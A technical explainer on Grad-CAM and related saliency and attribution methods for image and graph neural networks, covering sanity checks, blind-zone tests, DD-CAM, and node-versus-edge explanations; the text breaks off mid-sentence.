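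For this they modified VGG-16. They removed the last pooling step, which left 14 by 14 feature maps, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of those maps to the first fully connected layer. By tracing the effect back through the convolutions, they found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, could no longer affect the output.

The blind network still classified images well. After training on ImageNet, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Its highest-scoring class was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fact that subjects in ImageNet images tend to be centred.

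They then made two sets of pictures, each with one picture for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another of the same class. These composites have a visible seam, so for the second set they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that the lower animal lay mostly in the blind zone.

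The paper's score is the strength of the map in the blind zone divided by the strength of the whole map, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives average scores in percent. The last row, calculated for comparison, is the score of a map with the same heat everywhere, $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
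| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Equal heat everywhere | 49 | 49 |

Three other methods scored between 22.8% and 55.8%. All of the methods except HiResCAM give each channel a single weight. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, so the problem comes from the single weight, regardless of how it is calculated.

Because the ratio involves a square root, Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that only about 5% of the map's squared strength lies in the blind zone. The ratio also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points on the joined photographs. These pictures are a hard case, since the second animal activates the same channels as the first. Still, the correct ratio is zero, and the maps highlight an animal that cannot have affected the classifier's answer.

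HiResCAM scores zero here because it multiplies the activations by the gradient, which the cut makes exactly zero in the bottom nine rows. This result does not depend on Draelos and Carin's proof, which would not cover a network with several fully connected layers.

HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake in this network. Its enlarged map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the picture, although only 24% is cut off from the network. This is because the network uses the top five rows of the last feature maps, and those rows depend on pixels well below row 88. Even when a HiResCAM, Grad-CAM or CAM map correctly shows which positions in the feature maps the network used, enlarging it to the size of the picture does not show which pixels those positions depended on.

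### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a map would change if the network had learned something else. They showed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained network. A map can therefore look convincing without depending on the classifier.

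Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

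Grad-CAM and the plain pixel gradient passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The fine detail that guided backpropagation adds to a Grad-CAM map, such as the stripes of the tiger cat, is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned.

How clearly Grad-CAM passed depends on the measure used to compare maps. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the rank correlation between pixel values. Another was SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and pattern. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

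A rerun on other networks favoured Grad-CAM more clearly. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the rank correlation between maps from trained and randomised networks, averaged over 565 ImageNet pictures. For Grad-CAM it was −0.007 on VGG-16 and 0.020 on ResNet-50, where zero means the two pixel rankings are unrelated. Comparing the edges in the maps gave about 0.07 on both networks.

Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the learned weights, but not that the hot areas in the original map mattered. In ResNet-50, the map always depends on the learned weights because the channel weights come straight from the last layer, so a random last layer produces a random mixture of channels. The map in the 2-by-2 example also depends on the weights, yet half of its heat is in the wrong place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, therefore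 treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a sound method can also fail the tests. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit because it matters for the classification, but a random network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. The two maps may therefore look alike because of the task, not the explanation method.

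They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from the random one. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a chosen group of classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, its guided backpropagation maps marked only the photograph that determined the label, while the maps from an untrained network marked both. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the revised test.

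This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. It does not answer Selvaraju and colleagues' objection that the method gives almost the same map for every class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes within one network. They worry more broadly that a test both methods pass may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

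Guided backpropagation does worse than the plain gradient in tests that randomise the network. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that it did clearly better when they blurred the parts of the image that each map scored highest and measured how far the class score fell. They traced this conflict to two features of the randomisation tests.

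One problem is that random noise scores very well. SSIM includes a term for how much two maps vary together, and for unrelated noise that term is zero on average. A method that drew a new random picture each time would therefore get close to the best possible score, even though it would explain nothing. Plain gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

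The other is that randomising from the top leaves the layers below intact. If an early layer does not respond to a patch of plain grass, no layer above it can respond to that patch, whether its weights are learned or random. Regions with strong activations will also very likely still contribute strongly through random layers above. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and the test overrates a method whose map changes completely. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated.

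They conclude that researchers should use the tests only to check whether a method responds to randomisation at all, not to rank the methods that do. Neither they nor Yona and Greenfeld tested Grad-CAM, so its pass is still valid, but it is not a reason to prefer Grad-CAM to another method that also passes.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text. They also found that when a method multiplies by the input, the input's own pattern shows up in the map almost regardless of the weights. Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids this because it multiplies by feature maps rather than pixels. That is probably only partly true, since feature maps also tend to be strongest where the picture has something in it. The animals in Taimeskhanov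 and colleagues' blind zone lit up for that reason.

### A map for a cat that the network gave no chance

VGG-16 labelled the deliberately altered photograph "airliner" and gave "tiger cat" a probability of only $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, but Grad-CAM still located both the cat and the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness.

One could equally call this a failure to follow the prediction, because the network's answer changed completely and the maps for the two animals did not. If a map explains the network's behaviour, one might expect it to show some sign of such a large change.

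Part of the answer is that Grad-CAM uses the raw score, before softmax. With softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their raw scores, so the probabilities here imply that the raw score for "airliner" was about 37 points higher than the one for "tiger cat". In principle, the cat's score could have stayed the same while the airliner's rose, in which case an unchanged map for the cat would be faithful.

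The published probabilities show that the tampering did more than raise the score for "airliner". In the original photograph, "boxer" had a probability of 0.4 and "cat" 0.2. If "cat" there means "tiger cat", the boxer's raw score was about 0.7 higher than the cat's. After the tampering, the cat's score was about 8.7 higher than the boxer's. The gap between them moved by more than 9 points, so at least one of the two scores changed by more than 4.5. Rescaling can hide such changes because it removes each map's overall magnitude.

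A Grad-CAM map for "cat" can still locate the cat when the network misclassifies the image, which is useful for finding the cat. But that map does little to explain why the network answered "airliner". Explaining that requires a map for "airliner" or a method that starts from the network's decision.

### Searching for the channels that a decision needs

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of channels that is enough, on its own, for the network to give the same top answer. The search is based on delta debugging, which programmers use to cut a long input that crashes a program down to the few parts that cause the crash. DD-CAM removes channels by setting their feature maps to zero, while keeping the predicted class the same.

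In an example of the search with eight units, the decision needs only units 2 and 4. The algorithm first splits the eight units into halves. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the answer, but removing units 5 to 8 does not, so it discards units 5 to 8. It then splits the remaining four into pairs and finds that removing either pair would change the answer. It therefore tries single units, discarding unit 1 and later unit 3. It stops there because removing unit 2 or unit 4 would change the answer.

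Such a set is called 1-minimal because the network's prediction stays the same with only these units but changes if any one of them is removed. It may not be the smallest possible set, since finding that would take too much computation. If several 1-minimal sets exist, the method returns one of them. DD-CAM then weights the remaining channels and adds up their maps, much as Ablation-CAM does.

Khadka and colleagues test every channel only once for networks such as ResNet-50, in which each channel adds a separate amount to the score. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this can be false when some channels favour a rival class. Suppose three channels add 2, 3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its rival, for a total lead of 1. The search keeps the first two, because removing either would reverse the answer, and then removes the third, which raises the lead to 5. Removing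 the first channel would now leave the answer unchanged, but the search does not test it again.

Khadka and colleagues measured how much confidence a network lost on 2,000 ImageNet pictures when it received only what the map highlighted. For three VGG networks, the loss was 0.16 with DD-CAM and 0.19 with Grad-CAM. For three networks with average pooling, it was 0.14 with DD-CAM and 0.15 with Grad-CAM. The difference was far larger for two transformers, which lost 0.08 with DD-CAM and 0.79 with Grad-CAM. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 2 seconds per picture, while Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second at most.

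In a transformer, the units that DD-CAM selects are image patches, so they correspond to places in the image. In a convolutional network, the units are whole channels, each with a single weight, so DD-CAM has the same defect that Draelos and Carin found in Grad-CAM. The 2-by-2 example has only one channel. If that channel is necessary for the decision, DD-CAM selects it and shows both left-hand positions at full intensity, including the one that the classifier multiplies by zero.

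## What happens when Grad-CAM is applied to a graph network?

Draelos and Carin showed that Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong places because it averages gradients over positions, but that this doesn't happen in a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Pope and colleagues used a graph network with these final layers when they adapted Grad-CAM from images to graphs in 2019. Their maps therefore avoid the problem at the last layer, but the scores they used to compare explanation methods are harder to interpret.

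### Nodes in place of pixels

Their network has three graph convolutions of Kipf and Welling's type, with 128, 256 and 512 channels, followed by an average over all nodes and a softmax classifier. Write $F^l_{k,n}$ for the value of channel $k$ at node $n$ after layer $l$, and $N$ for the number of nodes. The image formulas then carry over with a node in place of each position. The gradient map is

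$$M^c_{\text{grad}}[n] = \left\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right)\right\rVert$$

where $X_n$ is the node's row of input features. The ReLU drops the features whose increase would lower the class score, and the norm combines the rest into one number. CAM uses the classifier's weights on the last layer:

$$M^c_{\text{CAM}}[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w^c_k F^3_{k,n}\right)$$

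Grad-CAM can use any layer $l$. It averages the gradient over the nodes and uses the result as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha^{l,c}_k = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^l_{k,n}}, \qquad M^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}[l,n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^{l,c}_k F^l_{k,n}\right)$$

On a graph network, Grad-CAM produces a heat map with one number per node and none for the edges. The heat map doesn't need to be enlarged to match the input, because every graph layer keeps one row of features per node, whereas an image network shrinks its feature maps.

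When a graph network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer after rescaling, as they do in image networks with the same ending. The gradient of the class score with respect to feature $k$ is $w^c_k/N$ at every node, so averaging it over the $N$ nodes gives CAM's weight $w^c_k$ divided by $N$.

This doesn't hold for earlier layers, which Pope and colleagues also used in a variant that averages the Grad-CAM maps of all three layers. In the layer before the last, a node's gradient depends on the weights it uses to pass its features to itself and its neighbours. In nitrobenzene, these weights add up to about 1.21 for the nitrogen and 0.85 for each oxygen, so ignoring the ReLU, the nitrogen's gradient is about 1.4 times an oxygen's. Grad-CAM replaces both gradients with the average over the molecule.

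The fourth method, excitation backpropagation, uses shares instead of gradients. It gives the chosen class a share of 1 and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to each unit's activation times its weight, ignoring negative weights. It repeats this down to the input. At each graph convolution, part of a node's share moves along the edges to its neighbours, but the final map again has only one number per node. A contrastive version isolates what is specific to the chosen class by subtracting the map for an imaginary class with the opposite weights.

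### Scene graphs and molecules

Pope and colleagues tested the methods on two kinds of graph. The scene graphs came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which online workers had labelled the objects and the relationships between them. Each object is a node, and its features are 2,048 numbers that an image network computed from the part of the photograph that shows it. The tasks included telling country scenes from urban ones and indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

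The researchers merged all relationships into a single edge type, so "man riding horse" and "man feeding horse" would give the same edge. They did this for simplicity and note that their methods could also be used on graph networks with several edge types. But no explanation of this network can show which type of relationship mattered, because its input didn't include that information.

The labels also made relationships between objects less important. Pope and colleagues assigned photographs to classes by keyword, and the keywords for "country" included "cow", "crops" and "sheep", so a photograph could be classed as a country scene just because it had a sheep in it. A network could probably do well on this task by recognising objects and ignoring the edges.

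The molecules came from three datasets. BBBP records whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, BACE records whether it inhibits the enzyme β-secretase, and the third, a task from TOX21, records whether it activates the oestrogen receptor.

Pope and colleagues compared the methods by three measures, each based on the nodes that a map marks for each of the two classes:

- Fidelity is the loss of accuracy after occluding every node with a value above 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two classes.
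- Contrastivity is the number of nodes marked for exactly one class, divided by the number marked for at least one.
- Sparsity is the share of nodes marked for neither class.

The paper's appendix, *Supplementary* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), illustrates contrastivity and sparsity with a molecule of 29 atoms. The two CAM maps mark 14 atoms in total, with no overlap. Contrastivity is therefore 14/14, or 100%, and sparsity is 1 − 14/29, or 52%. This molecule is far from typical, since the average sparsity for CAM on BBBP was only 6%.

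The table gives the results for country and urban scenes. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how much of the graph a map marks for one class. The formula is $(1-s)(1-c/2)$, where $s$ is the sparsity and $c$ is the contrastivity.

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity | Nodes marked for one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 | 0.02% | 11.7% | 88% |
| Grad-CAM, average of three layers | 0.26 | 58.4% | 0.6% | 70% |
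| Grad-CAM at the last layer (same as CAM) | 0.25 | 99.99% | 2.8% | 49% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 | 29.7% | 60.9% | 33% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.07 | 81.5% | 59.4% | 24% |

Pope and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the most suitable of these methods for graphs of moderate size. The gradient map has high fidelity, but they reject it for explaining a particular class because it marks the same nodes for both classes. For large graphs, they suggest contrastive excitation backpropagation because it marks fewer nodes.

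### Fidelity mostly follows the size of the map

Across the five datasets, the sparsity of last-layer Grad-CAM was between 3% and 9%, so its two maps together covered more than 90% of the nodes. The maps hardly overlapped, so occluding the nodes marked for one class removed nearly half of the graph on average. Almost any network would lose accuracy with that many nodes removed, whether or not the map had found the important ones.

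In the table, fidelity rises with the share of nodes marked. The estimates in the last column are rough because they combine averages over many graphs and assume the same cutoff for all three measures. Still, fidelity and the share of nodes marked give the same order, and that order is almost the same for indoor and outdoor scenes. The gradient map may have the highest fidelity simply because the test removed most of the graph.

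The low cutoff contributes to this. Pope and colleagues scaled the two maps of each molecule together so that all their values add up to 1. A molecule with 29 atoms has 58 values, which average about 0.017. If the cutoff of 0.01 applies to these values, an atom with well below average heat can still count as important.

Fidelity barely differs between the methods on two of the molecule datasets. It ranges from 0.17 to 0.19 on BBBP and from 0.35 to 0.38 on BACE, although by the same estimate the maps mark anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the atoms. This may be because accuracy can't fall much further once the network gives every damaged molecule the same label. Always choosing the more common label would still be right for 77% of the molecules in BBBP and 54% of those in BACE.

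On TOX21, the gradient map had a fidelity of 0.53, while the other methods scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The gradient map marked over 99% of the atoms, so its score mostly reflects how the network responds to an almost empty molecule. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) cites Pope and colleagues as an example of this kind of test and warns that it may use out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

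The published results do not include a control that occludes the same number of nodes at random, so it is unclear from them whether the nodes Grad-CAM highlighted mattered more than others. Later fidelity measures use the model's predicted probability instead of its accuracy and often compare explanations of equal size.

### Why the two maps hardly overlap

Grad-CAM's contrastivity was at least 99.99% on all five datasets. This is probably because there were only two classes, so it may not be strong evidence that Grad-CAM finds different nodes for different classes.

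Let $e_k$ be the average of channel $k$ over the nodes, $p_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$, and $t_c$ the correct answer, either 0 or 1. With the usual training loss for a softmax classifier, the gradient for a weight in the last layer is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w^c_k} = (p_c - t_c)\,e_k$$

The two predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do their target values, so the gradients for the two classes are equal and opposite. Each training step raises one weight by as much as it lowers the other, unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, also changes them. Their sum stays at its small random starting value while their difference grows, so after enough training $w^0_k$ is close to $-w^1_k$.

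Suppose the weights for "toxic" are 1 and −1, the weights for "harmless" are −1 and 1, and two atoms have the features (3, 1) and (1, 2). The atoms then score 2 and −1 for "toxic", and −2 and 1 for "harmless". After the ReLU, the first atom appears only on the "toxic" map and the second only on the "harmless" map, so contrastivity is 100% and sparsity is zero. Any features that do not give a score of exactly zero would produce the same two values, even if the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

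Pope and colleagues don't report the weights, so this is an inference, but it also fits their other results. With opposite weights, the gradients for the two classes are opposite at every layer. Most nodes have some input features with a positive gradient and some with a negative one, so the gradient map marks them for both classes, and contrastivity is close to zero. The three-layer version of Grad-CAM averages after the ReLU, so a node can appear on both maps if it favours one class at an early layer and the other at the last. Its contrastivity was only 29% to 60%, and its sparsity was below 1%.

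In the two-class graph network, Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes are roughly the positive and negative parts of a single map. They can still be correct, but near-perfect contrastivity is not evidence of this. Different maps are more informative in an image network with a thousand classes, where the weights for "tiger cat" and "boxer" do not have to be opposites.

### Cutting subgraphs out of a node map

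Pope and colleagues also turned their node maps into subgraphs. They kept every node with a Grad-CAM value above zero and all edges between those nodes. This usually leaves several separate pieces, called connected components, and they treated each piece with more than one node as a candidate explanation.

They then counted how often each substructure appeared across all the explanations and divided by how often it occurred in the whole dataset. Without this division, a common substructure would rank highly just because it was common. But a substructure that occurs only once gets a perfect ratio if it is marked that one time, so they reported only substructures that occurred more than ten times.

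In the scene graphs, most of the pieces had only two nodes. The top pairs were shelf and toiletries for indoor scenes, blue sky and clouds for outdoor scenes, ground and straw for country scenes, and pole and traffic lights for city scenes. Pope and colleagues put little weight on these results because they had constructed the classes themselves.

In the molecule datasets, groups with three halogen atoms, such as fluorine or chlorine, were prominent for BBBP, amides for BACE, and aromatic rings for TOX21. A companion paper, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), compares these with earlier chemical research and reports that Grad-CAM recovered groups already known to matter, including a carbon with three fluorines for crossing the blood-brain barrier. This makes the explanations plausible but does not establish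 that the network relied on these groups, since it could have used something that often occurs alongside them.

Higher sparsity was a disadvantage in one example from the companion paper, where contrastive excitation backpropagation marked too few atoms to show a whole benzene ring and Grad-CAM did better.

A higher cutoff gives smaller subgraphs. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) uses a seven-layer network and adds up each atom's Grad-CAM values from layers 1, 3 and 7, so each total reflects both the atom's immediate surroundings and wider ones. It then rescales the totals to between 0 and 1 and keeps only atoms above 0.7. Researchers chose both cutoffs, 0 and 0.7, and the same map can produce quite different subgraphs depending on which one is used.

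All these subgraphs include an edge because it joins two selected nodes. The method doesn't test whether the network needed that particular edge.

### Giving edges their own scores

Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, extended Grad-CAM to edges. They reasoned that an edge matters because of the information that passes along it. In the type of network they use as an example, node $v$ sends its neighbours the message $W h_v$, where $h_v$ holds its current features and $W$ is a learned matrix. They compute one Grad-CAM weight for each channel of these messages and score the edge between $v$ and $w$ by adding the results for the two messages that cross it:

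$$M[v,w] = \alpha\cdot W h_v + \alpha\cdot W h_w$$

An edge's score is the sum of the scores of the two nodes it joins. Two edges therefore get the same score if their pairs of nodes have equal totals, even if the network depends on only one of the edges.

The method was tested on three kinds of graph. The first was a synthetic graph, made by attaching 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes. A network was trained to predict each node's place in a house, and the edges of the house were the correct explanation. The second test used small molecules. A network was trained to detect the aromatic ones, and the correct explanation was the ring. In both tests, the score was the share of correct edges among the five or six ranked highest. The third test used citation and shopping networks, which have no known correct explanation. The top five edges were removed one by one, and the score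 was the sum of the falls in the model's output.

| Method | Houses | Aromatic rings | Edge removal on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Removing each edge in turn | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

LIME is a general explanation method that makes many random changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Here the changes weaken several edges at once. Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that LIME did best on real data because it accounts for interactions between edges. Methods that weaken or remove edges also have an advantage in the removal test.

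Grad-CAM did well on aromatic rings but was close to random wherever the network classified single nodes. Kasanishi and colleagues do not explain this difference, but averaging the gradient is a likely cause. When the network classifies one paper in Cora, the gradient is zero at every paper too far away to affect the prediction, but Grad-CAM applies the same averaged weights to all papers. A distant paper with strong features can therefore get a high score, much like the animals in the blind zone of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' image network. The plain gradient, which is not averaged over nodes, did far better on the single-node tasks.

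*Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, by Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, also supports this explanation. It uses the name Grad-CAM for a version that multiplies the gradient by the activation at each node without averaging, as HiResCAM does for images. This version was the best of the methods they tested on graphs with no information beyond their connections, including the same kind of graph with houses. They scored nodes instead of edges and used different networks, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, their result suggests that a Grad-CAM map for a single node should not use the averaged gradient.

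Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues provide better evidence for CAM in whole-graph classification than the fidelity scores do. They trained networks to detect known chemical groups and checked whether the maps marked the right atoms. They recommend CAM on graph convolutional networks where the architecture allows it, the same combination Pope and colleagues used.

### How current software gets from nodes to edges

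Researchers still use these maps. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) develops a significance test for CAM maps on graph convolutional networks. *MolLedger* (2026) proposes a network for predicting how the body handles a drug and includes Grad-CAM as a comparison method.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that most methods designed for graphs score edges. A cutoff then turns the scores into a subgraph. Grad-CAM scores nodes, so comparing it with these methods requires converting its node scores into edge scores. DIG, a software library for graph networks, gives each edge the mean of the scores of the two nodes it connects. Its default target sparsity is 0.7, which leaves out about 70% of the edges.

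Converting node scores to edge scores can change which atoms the explanation includes. Suppose Grad-CAM gives the nitrogen in nitrobenzene a score of 1, each oxygen 0.8, the carbon next to the nitrogen 0.4, and the other carbons 0. Keeping atoms above 0.5 selects the nitro group. If each bond's score is the mean of its two atoms' scores, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds score 0.9 and the nitrogen–carbon bond 0.7. Keeping bonds above 0.5 then also includes that carbon, although its own score was below the cutoff.

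Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, use this conversion with a cutoff of 0.5. They study networks that identify which particle produced a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Each node in the graph represents a particle splitting in two. They use the same cutoff for every type of jet but note that the best value may differ between types.

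When Patel and Ganguly applied Grad-CAM to one of their networks, it spread its scores for jets from Higgs bosons widely and gave weight to low-energy splittings. GNNShap, which scores edges directly by testing many combinations of them, concentrated on the high-energy splitting that physicists expect to matter. Patel and Ganguly suggest that the network uses the low-energy splittings as supporting context, so both maps could reflect splittings that the network uses. GNNShap's map is more plausible because it agrees with the expected physics, but that doesn't establish which map better describes the network.

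## Why can scores on nodes miss what a graph network uses?

A graph network's prediction can depend on which nodes are connected and by what kind of relation, which node scores leave out. Averaging the scores of two nodes gives a number for the edge between them but adds no information about that edge. Node scores also don't show how the network mixes the features of neighbouring nodes before scoring them, or which parts of the graph matter only in combination. An edge is either present or absent, so it cannot change slightly as a pixel can. Image networks share some of these problems, mostly in a milder form.

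### Edges are part of the input

Suppose three nodes a, b and c form a triangle, and each has the single feature 1. A network adds each node's feature to those of its neighbours, which gives 3 at every node. It then sums the three values, subtracts 8 and applies ReLU, for a score of 1. Without the edge between a and c, the nodes would hold 2, 3 and 2, and the score would be 0.

A second network ignores the edges. It adds up the three original features and subtracts 2, which also gives a score of 1. Grad-CAM gives the three nodes equal heat in both networks, so the two maps are identical after rescaling. But removing an edge would change only the first network's score.

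In some graphs the nodes have no features that distinguish them, and the structure alone determines the class. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* (Yuan, Yu, Gui and Ji, 2020) argues that studying individual nodes may then be meaningless. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues trained a network on such graphs in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020). Every node started with the feature 1, and the two classes differed only in how the graphs had grown. The network reached over 95% accuracy. Node scores highlighted relevant nodes but did not show whether a node mattered by itself or because of its connections.

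Gradients can also be computed for edges. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the plain gradient and guided backpropagation as methods that can score edges and edge features as well as nodes. In the triangle, the gradient for each edge is 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, so edge scores distinguish the two networks where the node map did not. The problem therefore comes from scoring only nodes, and a gradient method can avoid it. It does not arise for images because their pixels always form the same grid.

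### Features spread before the network scores them

In a tree-like graph where every node has three neighbours, a node's features after three layers draw on 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 22 nodes. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen's final features draw on eight of the nine atoms. CAM and last-layer Grad-CAM score these mixed features but assign each score to a single node. Yuan, Yu, Gui and Ji point out that this assumes the final features reflect the importance of the input at that node, which "may not be true".

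In a chain a–b–c, nodes a and c have the feature 1 and b has 0. At each layer, a node adds its neighbours' values to its own, so the values are 1, 2, 1 after the first layer and 3, 4, 3 after the second. If the class score is the sum of the final values, it is 10, and the last-layer map scores b highest, although b is the only node whose input is 0. Kipf and Welling's scaling narrows the gap, but b still scores highest, with 0.68 against 0.58 for a and c.

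One response is to average the maps from all layers, as Pope and colleagues did in one variant. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) does the same to get smoother scores. Averaging should help in deep networks, because earlier layers combine information from fewer nodes. It doesn't help in the chain, because b already has the highest value after the first layer.

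Another response is to multiply each node's input feature by its gradient. This gives 5 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c, which correctly shows where the information started. But b now looks irrelevant, although removing it would lower the score from 10 to 2 because a and c could no longer exchange messages. Like the last-layer map, which shows where information arrived, the input map doesn't show the route it took.

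Late positions in an image network also depend on many pixels. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence using the gradient of one late position with respect to each pixel. They found that the influence is roughly bell-shaped, peaking at the centre. Central pixels have more influence because they can reach the late position by many paths through the layers, while pixels at the margin have very few.

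With three layers of 3-by-3 filters whose weights are all equal, each output position depends on a 7-by-7 block of pixels. The centre pixel has 49 times as much influence as a corner pixel, and the central 3-by-3 block accounts for about half of the total influence. Influence falls off from the centre in a roughly bell-shaped curve. With $n$ layers, the width of the whole block grows in proportion to $n$, but the width of the bell grows only as $\sqrt n$. Luo and colleagues derived this for simplified networks, and networks with random weights and ReLU came close to the derived result. Training and shrinking the feature maps between layers both widen the bell.

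Enlarging an image map is therefore a reasonable approximation. It places the heat over the pixels that probably had the most influence, and the blur has a similar shape across the picture. It can still fail, as it did when the enlarged HiResCAM map showed no heat in some rows that the network could use.

Graphs have no such regularity. Three layers reach 7 nodes in a long chain, 22 in the tree, and hundreds next to a hub with hundreds of links. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) compares the spread of influence to a random walk. A walk that starts in a tree-like part of a graph covers only a small fraction of the nodes at first, then spreads quickly once it reaches a densely connected core. Even in the regular tree, two of the three edges at every node except the starting one lead further away, so the typical distance from the start grows in proportion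 to the number of layers rather than to its square root.

A graph map also looks more exact than it is because it has a separate value for every node, while an enlarged image map is visibly blurred.

### Parts that matter only together

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ represent two edges, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The three scores below all equal 1 when both edges are present.

| Score | Gradient for each edge | Fall after removing one edge | Fall after removing both |
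|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1e_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_1+e_2-1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row the network needs both edges, and in the second each edge contributes separately. The gradients are the same in both rows, so any map made from them is also the same. In the third row either edge is enough. Both gradients are zero, although removing both edges eliminates the entire score.

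*GNNExplainer* notes that in real tasks, an edge may matter only when another path closes a cycle with it. The contributions of the edge and the path then do not simply add up. Products of edge terms are common in graph networks because every layer multiplies by the adjacency matrix again. Schnake and colleagues conclude that a first-order analysis, which considers one edge at a time, is not suited to finding these interactions. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that the importance of nodes or edges does not translate directly into the importance of a subgraph, and introduces SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs.

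Individual scores need not come from gradients. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change a part causes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. In the third row it gives each edge ½ instead of 0, so it does not overlook redundant edges. But it also gives each edge ½ in the first row, so a reader who sees two scores of ½ cannot tell whether the network needs both edges or either one.

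The second derivative $\partial^2 S/\partial e_1\partial e_2$ separates the three cases. It is 1 when the network needs both edges, 0 when they contribute separately and −1 when either is enough. But this value describes a pair of edges, so a list of scores for single edges cannot include it.

This problem affects images just as much, which is why Gu and colleagues' TRACE searches for whole sets of regions.

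### An edge cannot change by a small amount

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but in an unweighted graph an edge can only appear or disappear. *GNNExplainer* argues that gradient methods are therefore unsuitable for explaining predictions on graphs. Gradients can already fail in image networks where the output has levelled off, and the paper argues that discrete inputs such as adjacency matrices make this worse, because the gradient may be very large but only over a very small interval.

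A single edge $e$ can illustrate the argument. Suppose the score is

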